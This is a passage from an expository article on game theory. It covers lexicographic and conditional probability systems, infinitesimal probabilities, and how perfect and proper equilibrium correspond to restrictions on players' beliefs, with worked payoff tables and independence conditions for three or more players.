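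The events corresponding to a player's information sets need not meet these conditions, and many game theorists define a CPS only for those events. Such a system can contain beliefs that no LPS produces. Suppose an opponent can quit, which ends the game, or choose one of four strategies, w₁ to w₄. At the same time, the player chooses between two tests. One shows whether the opponent's strategy is in {w₁, w₃} or {w₂, w₄}, and the other shows whether it is in {w₁, w₂} or {w₃, w₄}. The player is certain that the opponent will quit, but has the following beliefs conditional on each pair, with numbers from an example by Halpern.

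| Event | Belief |
|---|---|
| {w₁, w₃} | w₃ is twice as likely as w₁ |
| {w₂, w₄} | w₂ is twice as likely as w₄ |
| {w₁, w₂} | equally likely |
| {w₃, w₄} | equally likely |

The chain rule permits this because all four pairs have prior probability zero and none contains another. But in an LPS, two strategies with finite odds must first appear at the same level, so all four strategies would first appear together. At that level, w₃ would be twice as likely as w₁, w₄ as likely as w₃, and w₂ twice as likely as w₄. So w₂ would be four times as likely as w₁, but the third row of the table gives them equal probability.

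The conflict arises because the player's own choice of test determines which pairs they can observe, so the pairs overlap. Halpern shows that the conflict disappears if the events are sets of complete strategy profiles, which include the player's own strategy. Perfect recall then makes any two of a player's events either nested or disjoint, and every CPS on such events comes from at least one disjoint-support LPS. There may be several such LPSs, because a CPS that covers few events leaves many comparisons undetermined.

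### Infinitesimal probabilities

Hammond and Halpern also study infinitesimal probabilities as a source of conditional beliefs. If every state has a positive probability, even an infinitesimal one, Bayes' rule applies to every nonempty event. Player 2 might give (Out, L, R) the probabilities (1 − ε − ε², ε², ε), where ε is a positive infinitesimal. Given {L, R}, the probability of L is then ε²/(ε + ε²), or ε/(1 + ε). The nearest real number, called the standard part, is 0, the same μ that her LPS gave.

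Halpern proves that on a finite set every LPS has an equivalent infinitesimal distribution and vice versa, where equivalence again means the same ranking of all real-valued payoffs. Equivalent representations also give the same beliefs, because the standard part of each conditional probability equals the conditional probability from the first level of the LPS that gives the conditioning event positive probability. In Halpern's theorem, one infinitesimal distribution works for every utility function, whereas he reads the corresponding result of Blume and colleagues as leaving open whether the distribution must change with the person's utility function.

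CPSs correspond to infinitesimal distributions only under an equivalence that ignores infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities. The philosopher Vann McGee proved essentially this result in 1994 and concluded that "these two approaches amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees, because infinitesimal differences can affect choices. On a finite set, LPSs and infinitesimal distributions are equally expressive, and CPSs correspond only to the LPSs with disjoint supports.

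### What a CPS loses

Halpern gives a two-state example of the difference. One person holds the one-level LPS (1/2, 1/2) on states a and b, and another holds the two-level LPS (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0). Both have the same CPS: a has probability 1/2 given {a, b}, and each state is certain given itself. Level 1 of the two-level LPS never supplies a belief, because level 0 gives every nonempty event positive probability.

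Each person now chooses between a bet that pays 1 on a and a bet that pays 1 on b. The person with one level is indifferent. The person with two levels expects (1/2, 1) from the bet on a and (1/2, 0) from the bet on b, and takes the bet on a. But if the bet on b pays any amount r above 1, this person takes it instead, because its expected payoff at level 0 is r/2, which is more than 1/2. No CPS produces both choices. If the probability of a is exactly 1/2, the person is indifferent at equal stakes, and if it is any higher, the person still prefers the bet on a when r is only slightly above 1. An infinitesimal distribution can produce both choices, with probabilities 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε.

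The same thing can happen in a game tree. In Siniscalchi's modified matching pennies, Ann chooses H or T while Bob chooses h, t or o. If they choose H and o, Ann then chooses L or R. Her payoffs are as follows.

| | h | t | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, then L | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| H, then R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Ann expects h and t with probability 1/2 each, so all three strategies tie at level 0. If her level 1 gives o probability 1, "H, then L" earns 2 at that level and T earns −1, so she plays H. If level 1 gives t probability 9/10 and o probability 1/10, "H, then L" earns 1/5 and T earns 4/5, so she plays T. The two lists give her the same belief at each of her two information sets, and the same CPS. Only the second list has overlapping supports, since t appears at both levels.

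In these two examples, the CPS leaves open a choice between options that do not dominate each other. Admissibility matters when a state has probability zero at the moment of choice. In another of Siniscalchi's games, Ann can take 2 immediately or pass the move to Bob. Bob can end the game, which also gives Ann 2, or pass the move back, after which she can take 4. Passing and then taking 4 weakly dominates taking 2 immediately. But if Ann is certain that Bob would end the game, both strategies give her 2, and both are weakly sequentially rational. If her LPS has "Bob ends the game" at the first level and "Bob passes back" at the second, taking 2 immediately earns (2, 2) and passing and then taking 4 earns (2, 4), so she passes.

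Ann's CPS specifies what she would believe if Bob passed back, and that belief would break this tie, but she doesn't use it when she makes her first move. Blume and colleagues draw the same contrast with sequential equilibrium, where players turn to a later theory only if events contradict the earlier ones. Players with LPSs take every level into account from the start, which is why full support makes their choices admissible.

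A theorist could rebuild a disjoint-support list from the CPS and have the player use all of its levels. This would restore admissibility but could destroy a mixed equilibrium that needs overlapping supports. In the previous section's example, the CPS omits the weight that player 1's level 1 puts on Centre, and without that weight he stops mixing.

CPSs can also represent some conditional preferences that LPSs cannot, as Halpern notes, crediting Geir Asheim and Andrés Perea (2005). Myerson's theory gives a player a separate preference relation for each event, and these relations need not be consistent with one another in the way an LPS requires. In the game with Bob, Ann is indifferent between her two strategies given that he ends the game, and prefers passing given that he passes back. She would then have to prefer passing overall under an LPS with full support, but can remain indifferent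 under a CPS.

### Whether beliefs at information sets are enough

Many theorists of dynamic games nevertheless work with conditional beliefs alone. Conditional beliefs have a central role in the epistemic game theory of sequential games, which studies what players believe about each other's strategies and beliefs, according to *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023). The case for this approach is that a player chooses at an information set, and the belief there determines the expected payoff of each choice. If that belief proves wrong, the player will have another belief at the next information set. On this view, a player who breaks ties by considering states of probability zero is being more cautious than rationality requires.

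Conditional beliefs are also enough to model some of the main forms of strategic reasoning. Guarino (2023) studies games that specify only how players rank the outcomes, and calls a strategy sequentially rational if it is optimal for some utility function and some CPS. He uses this definition to derive a procedure that eliminates strategies step by step and captures the implications of forward induction. In generic games with perfect information, the procedure selects the unique backward-induction outcome.

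Even the coherence that a CPS imposes across information sets may not affect what players do. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, compare three increasingly strict requirements on beliefs:

- Forward consistency requires players to update earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever possible.
- Standard consistency adds that the same information about the others must lead to the same belief about them.
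- Complete consistency requires a CPS on all nonempty events, which excludes the conflicting odds in the example with four strategies.

In one of their games, Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe chooses whether to quit or continue, and she is certain that he will quit. If he continues, forward consistency allows her belief about his next move to depend on whether she went Left or Right, even though she learns the same thing about him either way. The stricter requirements forbid this. But if Isa goes Right, what she would have believed after Left doesn't affect whether her strategy is optimal. Battigalli and colleagues prove that all three requirements give the same predictions under strong rationalizability, a solution concept based on forward-induction reasoning. They caution that the choice of requirement may matter for solution concepts that add restrictions on beliefs specific to the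 situation.

These results weaken the case for LPSs as a general theory of dynamic play, but they concern rationalizability, which does not require players' beliefs about each other to be correct. Siniscalchi also raises a problem that these results do not solve. If players are only sequentially rational, an experimenter cannot test what they would believe at information sets that play does not reach.

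His example has the same payoffs as the outside-option game. Suppose player 2 is certain that player 1 will choose Out, but would be certain of R if he did not. Before play, the players report their strategies, and the experimenter offers player 2 a choice between a payment of 1 if player 1 has reported R and a payment of 0.5 if he has reported either L or R. Since she expects him to report Out, she expects nothing from either payment and may choose the second, even though this does not reflect her conditional belief. With the LPS Out, R, L, the first payment earns (0, 1, 0) and the second earns (0, 0.5, 0.5), so she chooses the first, which reveals her conditional belief.

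Siniscalchi's solution uses less than a full LPS. He considers sequences of probability distributions that give positive probability to every information set where the player moves, and whose conditional beliefs converge to the player's own. A strategy is structurally rational if it maximises the player's expected payoff, calculated before play, under every distribution in at least one such sequence. Every structurally rational strategy is weakly sequentially rational, and the converse holds when the payoffs meet certain genericity conditions. Under this criterion, player 2 chooses the payment on R, and Ann passes the move to Bob. Both T and "H, then L" are structurally rational in the matching-pennies game, because different sequences can break the tie in different ways.

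Structural rationality does not guarantee admissibility, however. In a game with simultaneous moves, it only requires a strategy to maximise expected payoff under the player's initial belief. So in Blume's two-by-two game, where player 1 is certain of Right, he can play Bottom even though Top weakly dominates it. Perfect equilibrium excludes Bottom, so a theory of beliefs that accounts for perfect equilibrium must use the later levels even when no player has to revise a belief.

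## Perfect and proper equilibrium as conditions on beliefs

In their second 1991 paper, Blume and colleagues build a theory in which players use every level of their beliefs from the start. They define one equilibrium concept for players who hold LPSs, then show that perfect and proper equilibrium follow from restrictions on the later levels. Players choose whole strategies in advance, so the theorems concern the normal-form versions of both concepts.

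### Lexicographic Nash equilibrium

A lexicographic Nash equilibrium specifies a mixed strategy σⁱ for each player i, and an LPS pⁱ that describes what player i believes about the others' strategies. It must meet two conditions:

- Level 0 of pⁱ gives each combination of the others' strategies the same probability as their mixed strategies do, which is the product of the individual probabilities.
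- If σⁱ gives a strategy a positive probability, then a is optimal under pⁱ. For every other strategy b, (E₀uⁱ(a), …, E_Kuⁱ(a)) ≥_L (E₀uⁱ(b), …, E_Kuⁱ(b)).

Blume and colleagues state the optimality condition in terms of beliefs. If one player gives another player's strategy positive probability at level 0, that strategy must be optimal for the player who would use it. They call this a "knowledge of rationality" requirement, and it doesn't apply to strategies that first appear at later levels. A theorist could then define equilibrium by beliefs alone, without mixed strategies, and nobody would have to randomise. If player 2 "mixes" between l and r, that just means player 1 is unsure which she will choose. Blume and colleagues keep mixed strategies only to make comparison with the older definitions easier.

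Neither condition restricts the later levels, so the lexicographic Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. A strategy that is optimal under an LPS must maximise expected payoff at level 0, which matches the other players' strategies, so every lexicographic Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, any Nash equilibrium meets both conditions if each player holds a one-level LPS that matches the others' strategies.

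Blume and colleagues point out that sequential equilibrium would also reduce to Nash equilibrium if beliefs were unrestricted, so that a player at an information set could believe that play was elsewhere in the tree. In both cases, the refinement comes from the restrictions on beliefs.

### Full support and perfect equilibrium

With two players, a strategy profile is a perfect equilibrium if and only if it is part of a lexicographic Nash equilibrium in which both players' LPSs have full support.

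To prove that full support is sufficient, we can turn each list into trembles. The nested mixtures of player 1's list are fully mixed strategies for player 2 that converge to her equilibrium strategy. If the r's are small enough, player 1 ranks his strategies against these mixtures as he does under the list, so each strategy he uses is a best reply to them. The same holds for player 2. The equilibrium is therefore a limit of fully mixed profiles to which it is a best reply, so it is perfect.

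For the converse, suppose (σ¹, σ²) is perfect. Choose one fully mixed profile (τ¹, τ²) from the sequence of trembles, so that σ¹ is a best reply to τ² and σ² is a best reply to τ¹. Give player 1 the two-level list (σ², τ²) and player 2 the list (σ¹, τ¹). Each player's strategy is then optimal at both levels, and the lists have full support because τ¹ and τ² are fully mixed. For perfection, a player's beliefs therefore need only two levels, a main theory and one alternative that gives positive probability to every strategy of the opponent.

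### Respect for preferences and proper equilibrium

Full support does not determine the order in which the other player's unused strategies appear. The ε-perfect profiles in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) also leave this order open, because the same probability bound, ε, applies to every suboptimal strategy, however bad it is. Myerson's proper equilibrium restricts the order by requiring worse mistakes to be much less likely than less harmful ones.

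Blume and colleagues express this in terms of beliefs. A pair of LPSs respects preferences if, whenever a player strictly prefers strategy a to strategy b, the opponent believes that a is infinitely more likely than b. So a player must be indifferent between two strategies that first appear at the same level of the opponent's LPS, but may also be indifferent between strategies that first appear at different levels.

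In two-player games, a strategy profile is a proper equilibrium if and only if it is part of a lexicographic Nash equilibrium whose beliefs have full support and respect preferences. Blume and colleagues illustrate both theorems with a symmetric game.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). M weakly dominates T, so full support rules out (T, L), because player 1 prefers M to T once he gives C or R positive probability at some level.

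The profile (M, C) is perfect. Suppose player 1's list is C, then L, then R, with probability 1 on one strategy at each level, and player 2's list is M, then T, then B. Player 1 expects the following payoffs.

| Player 1's strategy | Level 0 (C) | Level 1 (L) | Level 2 (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 |

M ties with B at level 0 and beats it at level 1, so M is optimal. By symmetry, C is optimal for player 2. Both lists have full support, which confirms that the equilibrium is perfect.

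These beliefs do not respect preferences, however. Player 1 prefers B to T, with payoffs of 2 and 1 at level 0, but player 2 thinks T is infinitely more likely than B. Changing the later levels of player 1's list would not help, because level 0 must be C in this equilibrium, and that already makes B better than T. To respect preferences, player 2 must therefore believe that B is infinitely more likely than T. With the list M, then B, then T, she expects (2, 2, 1) from C and (2, 3, 0) from R, so she chooses R. Other lists with the required order lead to the same choice, since C and R give her the same payoff against M and R gives her a higher payoff against B. (M, C) is therefore not proper.

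The equilibrium (B, R) is proper. When player 1's list is R, C, L, he expects payoffs of (3, 2, 0) from B, (2, 2, 1) from M and (1, 1, 1) from T. He therefore ranks B first, M second and T third, and player 2's list has the same order.

### Why the theorem on proper equilibrium holds

The proof again turns lists into trembles, but it must also show that worse mistakes become relatively rare. Let m be the smallest positive probability in player 2's list. If a strategy first appears at level k, the nested mixture gives it probability at least r₁ × … × r_k × (1 − r_{k+1}) × m, where the product of the r's is 1 when k is 0. A strategy that first appears later has probability at most r₁ × … × r_{k+1}. The later strategy is therefore at most r_{k+1}/[(1 − r_{k+1})m] times as likely as the earlier one, and this bound goes to zero as the r's do.

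If player 1 strictly prefers a to b, respect for preferences requires a to be at an earlier level than b in player 2's list. The bound then makes b's probability small enough relative to a's to satisfy Myerson's definition. For example, if player 2's list in the outside-option game is Out, then R, then L, and both r's are 0.01, the mixture gives Out 0.99, R 0.0099 and L 0.0001, so L is 1/99 as likely as R. If both r's are 0.001, the ratio falls to 1/999.

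Conversely, Blume and colleagues start from a sequence of ε-proper profiles and apply the subtraction procedure described earlier to the joint distribution over both players' strategies. They derive each player's list from the resulting LPS, so both lists come from the same trembles. If the lists did not respect preferences, some player would strictly prefer a to b even though b appeared no later than a in the opponent's list. The probability of b relative to a would then stay above some positive number along the sequence. But a would eventually earn more than b against the trembles, so by Myerson's rule that ratio would have to go to zero, which is a contradiction.

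### A game that needs overlapping supports

The lists in the three-by-three game have disjoint supports. In the game mentioned earlier as an exception, player 1 has these payoffs.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If player 2's payoffs are the negatives of these, the game has only one Nash equilibrium, which is therefore also perfect and proper. Player 1 mixes equally in that equilibrium.

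Top's payoff is 2 higher than Bottom's against Left or Right and 2 lower against Centre. For player 1 to stay indifferent, Centre must therefore have probability 1/2 at every level, including the level where Right first appears. Blume and colleagues use (0, 1/2, 1/2) for level 1, which gives both strategies an expected payoff of 1/2.

The overlap disappears if player 2 has two identical copies of Centre. Player 1 can then put one copy at level 0 with Left and the other at level 1 with Right. In their 1989 overview, Blume and colleagues observed that averaging two disjoint-support lists level by level can also create overlaps. They suspected that this was related to why general LPSs suit normal-form refinements while disjoint-support lists suit refinements for game trees, but they left the exact connection open.

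### Properness and forward induction

Proper equilibrium does not capture the forward-induction argument for entering in the outside-option game. It requires players to interpret deviations in light of the deviator's preferences, but it evaluates those deviations against the other player's equilibrium strategy. When player 1 expects r, he prefers Out to R and R to L, so player 2's list must be Out, then R, then L, and under that list she chooses r. Player 1's list of r, then l likewise respects player 2's preferences, so the equilibrium (Out, r) is proper.

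In the other proper Out equilibrium, with q = 1/4, player 2's list must first give L and R positive probability at the same level, in the ratio of three to one. Respect for preferences then requires indifference between L and R at level 0 and at any later levels. A second level concentrated on l would make L better than R, and player 2 would stop mixing. A one-level list that gives l probability 1/4 has full support and avoids the problem.

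The forward-induction argument depends on what player 1 could earn from L if player 2 responded with l. Respect for preferences does not take that response into account when player 1 expects r.

Blume and colleagues make the relationship more precise with a corollary. If a lexicographic Nash equilibrium has beliefs that have full support and respect preferences, and all of one player's least preferred strategies are deleted, the rest of the equilibrium is an equilibrium of the smaller game, with beliefs that still have both properties.

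The deleted strategies all first appear later in the opponent's list than the remaining strategies, so the opponent can end the list just before the first level that contains a deleted strategy and still cover every remaining one. Removing later levels can create ties but cannot reverse a preference, so the equilibrium strategies are still optimal. Conditioning the list on the remaining strategies would not always work. In the game with overlapping supports, conditioning on the strategies other than Right would give Centre probability 1 at level 1, and player 1 would no longer mix.

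The corollary gives another way to reject (M, C) in the three-by-three game, where T is player 1's least preferred strategy. If we delete T, R weakly dominates C for player 2, because both yield 2 against M, while against B R yields 3 and C yields 2. (M, C) is therefore not perfect in the reduced game, so it is not proper in the original game.

Kohlberg and Mertens proved a stronger property for stable sets in 1986. If a strategy is an inferior reply in every equilibrium in a stable set, deleting it leaves a game with a stable set contained in the original stable set, even if the deleted strategy is not the player's worst. Blume and colleagues call their property weaker because it depends on the order of deletion.

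The outside-option game shows how much the order can matter. R is an inferior reply in every Out equilibrium because its payoff is at most 1. If we delete R, l weakly dominates r, and no Out equilibrium is perfect in the remaining game. But in the equilibrium where player 1 expects r, we can delete only L, his least preferred strategy, under the corollary. Player 2 then has even more reason to choose r.

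### Beliefs in place of mistakes

The theorems change what a theorist has to defend, but they do not select any new equilibria. A theorist who uses trembles to defend perfect equilibrium has to explain why players make mistakes, or why they should choose as if they did. With LPSs, players can be certain of one another's strategies at level 0 and make no mistakes. The dispute over (M, C) is then about whether player 2, who expects M, should find T a more plausible alternative than B.

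The lists also follow from axioms about one person's choices, which give each player a single utility function. According to *Negative results in the theory of games with lexicographic utilities*, when players have lexicographic utilities instead, some normal-form games have equilibria but no proper equilibrium or stable set, and some extensive-form games have equilibria but no sequential or perfect ones. With ordinary utilities, every finite game has a proper equilibrium, so by the theorem every finite two-player game has a lexicographic Nash equilibrium whose beliefs have full support and respect preferences.

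Admissibility is another reason to use LPSs, because it appears to conflict with confidence in an opponent's rationality. In a game from *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008), Bob will play L if he is rational. If Ann thinks he is rational, it seems she should give L probability 1, but admissibility seems to require her to give R positive probability too. With an LPS, she can put L at level 0 and R at a later level.

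Blume connects admissible choice with the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a person should prefer one option to another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some event that the person has not dismissed as irrelevant. In the earlier game, Ann would violate this principle by taking 2 immediately, unless she had dismissed the possibility that Bob passes the move back.

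The conditions also apply where it makes no sense to talk about an opponent's mistakes. Kambhampati studies mechanism-design problems in which the opponent is fictitious and chooses the buyers' types to minimise the designer's payoff. To respect this opponent's preferences, the designer's beliefs must make types that give the designer a lower payoff infinitely more likely than types that give a higher one. When there are finitely many mechanisms, this condition and full support together select exactly those that are optimal under the leximin rule, which maximises the lowest payoff, then the second lowest, and so on.

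Full support alone often leaves many mechanisms. When a monopolist designs a menu for buyers of more than two types, full support permits substantial distortions for the intermediate types, while respect for preferences leaves a single, efficient mechanism. When a profit-maximising firm provides a public good, respect for preferences also selects a single mechanism, but one that can become severely inefficient as the number of people grows. The restriction on later beliefs can therefore determine the outcome even when all the candidate mechanisms do equally well in the worst case.

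The case for LPSs is stronger for perfect equilibrium than for proper equilibrium. Full support requires only that players keep every possibility in mind, and it follows from a strengthened axiom of individual choice. Respect for preferences restricts what one player believes about another, so no axiom about a single person's choices can justify it. Blume notes that Myerson motivated proper equilibrium by appealing to beliefs about mistakes. A player who sees an opponent's strategy as a possible mistake has some reason to think it less likely the more it would lower the opponent's payoff. If the later levels are alternative theories of the opponent's behaviour, they need not follow this order.

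### Three or more players

In a two-player game, each player has beliefs about only one opponent, and nobody else holds beliefs about that opponent. With three players, two of them may disagree about the third, and each may believe that the other two will deviate together. Neither can occur at level 0, which must match the product of the players' mixed strategies, but both can occur at later levels.

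Full support alone therefore no longer guarantees perfection. Blume and colleagues prove that full support selects the Nash equilibria in admissible strategies, and with three or more players, some of these can fail to be perfect. They recover the earlier theorems by adding two conditions. First, the players' lists must all come from one LPS over complete strategy profiles, which is their version of Aumann's common prior assumption. Second, that LPS must satisfy strong independence, meaning that independent trembles by the players can generate it.

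| Restrictions on beliefs | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nash | Nash |
| Full support | Perfect | Nash in admissible strategies |
| Full support, common prior, strong independence | Perfect | Perfect |
| Full support, respect for preferences, common prior, strong independence | Proper | Proper |

Selten's definition requires every player's strategy to be a best reply along the same sequence of trembles, with players randomising independently in each profile of that sequence. The added conditions reproduce this requirement, which does not affect the set of perfect equilibria when there are only two players. When one LPS satisfies strong independence, some sequence of its nested mixtures consists of products of individual mixed strategies. These mixed strategies provide a single sequence of trembles for everyone, so the two-player proofs and the deletion corollary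 carry over.

Blume and colleagues consider strong independence stringent and "perhaps not totally compelling" as a principle of individual choice. Several definitions of independence are equivalent for a single probability distribution but not for an LPS.

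## Independence between players

When player 3 faces players 1 and 2, player 3 has beliefs about pairs of strategies. Noncooperative game theory assumes that players 1 and 2 choose separately, so player 3 should learn nothing about one from what the other did. Mongin (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, observes that the usual choice axioms, such as Savage's, yield only the defining properties of a probability measure. Independence is not one of these properties, so a theorist has to add it as a separate condition.

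With a single probability distribution, the probability of each pair of strategies is the product of their individual probabilities if and only if conditioning on one player's strategy never changes preferences among bets on the other's. These two conditions are not equivalent for an LPS.

### Three definitions

Blume and colleagues compare three definitions, given here from weakest to strongest:

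- **S-independence:** Level 0 is a product of one distribution per player.
- **Preference independence:** Take two acts whose payoffs do not depend on player 1's strategy. The person must rank them in the same way whichever of player 1's strategies they condition on, and the same must hold for every other player.
- **Strong independence:** Some distribution with infinitesimal probabilities represents the same preferences as the LPS and is exactly a product.

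Every lexicographic Nash equilibrium satisfies S-independence by definition, so this condition rules out no equilibria, and it places no restriction on the later levels.

Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose C or D. CD means that player 1 chooses C and player 2 chooses D. Player 3 has the following LPS.

| Level | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
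| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Level 0 is a product distribution that assigns probability 1 to players 1 and 2 both choosing C, so the LPS is S-independent. But player 3 thinks that if either player deviates from C, both probably do. Player 3's conditional list for player 2 puts C before D if player 1 chose C, but D before C if player 1 chose D. Player 3 would therefore bet on player 2 choosing C in the first case and D in the second, which violates preference independence.

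Strong independence fails too. Suppose players 1 and 2 independently choose D with infinitesimal probabilities a and b. Then DD has probability ab and DC has probability a(1 − b). The ratio of the first to the second is b/(1 − b), which is infinitesimal, so no product distribution can place DD before DC. Ordinary trembles show the same pattern. If each player deviates with probability 0.1, exactly one deviates with probability 0.18 and both with probability 0.01. If each deviates with probability 0.01, these figures fall to 0.0198 and 0.0001.

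Swapping levels 1 and 2 gives a strongly independent list: CC, then CD and DC with equal probability, then DD. Halpern uses a similar case to show why the definition requires only *some* equivalent product distribution. If each player chooses D with probability ε and DD has probability ε², the joint distribution is a product. If DD has probability ε³ instead, and the other probabilities change so that each player still chooses D with probability ε, the distribution is no longer a product. Both distributions represent the same preferences, so nobody could tell which one player 3 held from player 3's choices.

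Preference independence depends on the whole conditional list, so agreement at the first level is not enough. In another of Halpern's examples, player 1 has three strategies. Given one choice by player 2, player 3's conditional list for player 1 has the first strategy at the first level and the other two, with equal probability, at the second level. Given player 2's other choice, the first level is the same, but at the second level the third strategy is twice as likely as the second strategy. Player 3 is certain of the first strategy in both cases, but is indifferent between equal bets on the second and third strategies in one case and prefers the bet on the third in the other.

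Battigalli and Veronesi (1996) proved in *A Note on Stochastic Independence without Savage-Null Events* that, for lists with disjoint supports, preference independence is equivalent to an independence condition on the corresponding CPS.

### Myerson's example

Blume and colleagues show that preference independence is weaker than strong independence, using an example that Roger Myerson gave them. Player 1 has strategies a₁, a₂ and a₃, and player 2 has b₁, b₂ and b₃. The joint probabilities are as follows, where ε is a positive infinitesimal.

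| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 − 2ε − 4ε² − 2ε³ − ε⁴ | ε | 2ε² |
| a₂ | ε | ε² | ε³ |
| a₃ | ε² | ε³ | ε⁴ |

In every row, b₁ is infinitely more likely than b₂, and b₂ infinitely more likely than b₃. The factor of 2 in the first row doesn't change this, because doubling an infinitesimal leaves it infinitely smaller than the entry before it. All the rows therefore give the same conditional preferences, and so do all the columns, so preference independence holds.

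If the probabilities were products pᵢqⱼ, they would have to satisfy

(p₁q₃)/(p₃q₁) = (p₁q₂)/(p₂q₁) × (p₂q₃)/(p₃q₂).

In the table, both ratios on the right are 1, while the ratio on the left is 2. Any other infinitesimal distribution that represents the same preferences can change these ratios only infinitesimally, so the LPS is not strongly independent. Preference independence does not detect this failure because it compares only cells in the same row or column, and (a₁, b₃) and (a₃, b₁) share neither.

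The difference can affect which equilibria are ruled out. Blume and colleagues report that the example can be turned into a game with a non-proper equilibrium whose beliefs meet every condition in their theorem on proper equilibrium, except that they satisfy preference independence instead of strong independence. In one such game, player 3 can either pass, for a payoff of 0, or take either side of one of three bets.

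| Bet | One side wins | The same side loses |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 if (a₁, b₂) | 1 if (a₂, b₁) |
| Second | 1 if (a₂, b₃) | 1 if (a₃, b₂) |
| Third | 1 if (a₁, b₃) | 2 if (a₃, b₁) |

Players 1 and 2 each get 2, 1 or 0 from their first, second or third strategy, whatever anyone else does. They choose a₁ and b₁, and player 3 passes. Under Myerson's probabilities, all three bets are fair at every level, so passing is optimal. The beliefs also respect the preferences of players 1 and 2. Player 3 is indifferent among all seven options, so the levels in which player 3 takes a bet can come after the others.

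Now let players 1 and 2 tremble independently with any positive probabilities. Passing is a best reply only if all three bets are fair, which requires p₁q₂ = p₂q₁, p₂q₃ = p₃q₂ and p₁q₃ = 2p₃q₁. The first two equations imply p₁q₃ = p₃q₁, which contradicts the third. So at least one bet always has a side with a positive expected payoff, and the equilibrium is not even perfect.

### Whether strong independence is justified

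Blume and colleagues have doubts about strong independence. They call preference independence "perhaps the most compelling from a decision-theoretic perspective", since it directly restricts how a person ranks acts. Strong independence requires that at least one of the many infinitesimal distributions representing the person's preferences be a product distribution, but the preferences do not single out any of them. They suggest studying refinements based on weaker forms of independence, which may allow different players' trembles to be correlated.

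The description in terms of independent trembles is easier to interpret. Blume and colleagues say it is straightforward to show that this description is equivalent to the definition above, but Halpern could prove the equivalence only when the infinitesimal probabilities belong to a number system with the same first-order properties as the real numbers. He left open whether the result holds without that restriction.

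Another argument for strong independence is that if players 1 and 2 act separately, each player's chance of deviating depends only on that player, so the odds in Myerson's example cannot arise. This argument is about how the game is played, and someone who suspects that the deviations have a common cause has no reason to accept it.

### One list for each player

Govindan and Klumpp (2002), in *Perfect equilibrium and lexicographic beliefs*, build independence into the beliefs instead of testing for it afterwards. They object to starting from an LPS on strategy profiles, which they interpret as an outside observer's assessment from which the players derive their own beliefs. If independence fails, the marginals (the LPSs implied for each player separately) do not determine the joint LPS. They also see no finite procedure for checking whether a sequence of mixed strategies could generate a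 given joint LPS.

The lists for C and D show that two joint lists can have equivalent marginals even when only one of them is independent. The joint list (CC; DD; half CD and half DC) is not independent, and its marginal for each player is (C; D; half C and half D). The joint list (CC; half CD and half DC; DD) is independent, and its marginal for each player is (C; half C and half D; D). Both marginals are equivalent to (C; D), so they represent the same preferences.

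Govindan and Klumpp argue that if players act independently, alternative theories of the game should come from alternative theories about each player. They also give the practical reason that economists choosing among a model's perfect equilibria, for example by forward induction, usually ask what each player might plausibly have done instead.

The construction therefore starts with one LPS for each player, shared by all of that player's opponents. Let player 1's list be p₀, …, p_K and player 2's be q₀, …, q_K. The joint list is a product LPS whose level k is the average of all the products pᵢ × qⱼ with i + j = k. With more opponents, each product has one factor per opponent, and the indices again sum to k.

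If both players have the list C; D, the formula gives:

| Level | Products | Joint belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p₀ × q₀ | CC |
| 1 | p₀ × q₁ and p₁ × q₀ | half CD and half DC |
| 2 | p₁ × q₁ | DD |

The formula adds the indices because each level stands for a size of tremble. If player 1 uses pᵢ with a weight proportional to tⁱ and player 2 uses qⱼ with a weight proportional to tʲ, where t is a small number, the pair has a weight proportional to tⁱ⁺ʲ. Pairs with the same i + j have weights of comparable size, so they belong to the same level.

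Level 1 in the table is correlated, since exactly one player deviates in it. Govindan and Klumpp point out that this correlation follows from the independence of the deviations. Requiring every level to be a product would therefore be a mistake. It would exclude the independent list in the table but admit CC; DD; CD; DC. Each level of that second list is trivially a product because it is a single pair, but the list is not independent, since the double deviation comes before either single one.

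It is easy to check whether a joint list has been built with the formula. Level 0 must be a product, and its factors are the first levels of the players' lists. Solving systems of linear equations then gives the later levels one at a time. Govindan and Klumpp use these lists to characterise perfect equilibrium with a bounded number of levels.

### Every independent list has a product form

Govindan and Klumpp prove that every independent LPS is equivalent to one whose levels come from their formula, so the equal weights in the average, though they look arbitrary, exclude no independent beliefs. For example, if player 2 is three times as likely to deviate as player 1, level 1 should give CD probability 3/4 and DC probability 1/4, and the formula can produce an equivalent LPS. Their definition of independence is slightly narrower than strong independence because it allows only probabilities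 that are ratios of polynomials in a single infinitesimal t.

To prove this, they write the product distribution using one polynomial in t for each strategy. They then rescale t and multiply all of a player's polynomials by a common factor. Neither step changes the preferences that the joint distribution represents. With a suitable scale and factor, each player's coefficients on each power of t are nonnegative and sum to one across that player's strategies. The coefficients of tⁱ are then level i of that player's list.

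For the odds of three to one, suitable lists are C; 2/3 C and 1/3 D; 7/9 C and 2/9 D for player 1, and C; D; C for player 2. The formula gives these joint levels:

| Level | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | 16/27 | 6/27 | 2/27 | 3/27 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 7/18 | 1/6 | 1/9 |

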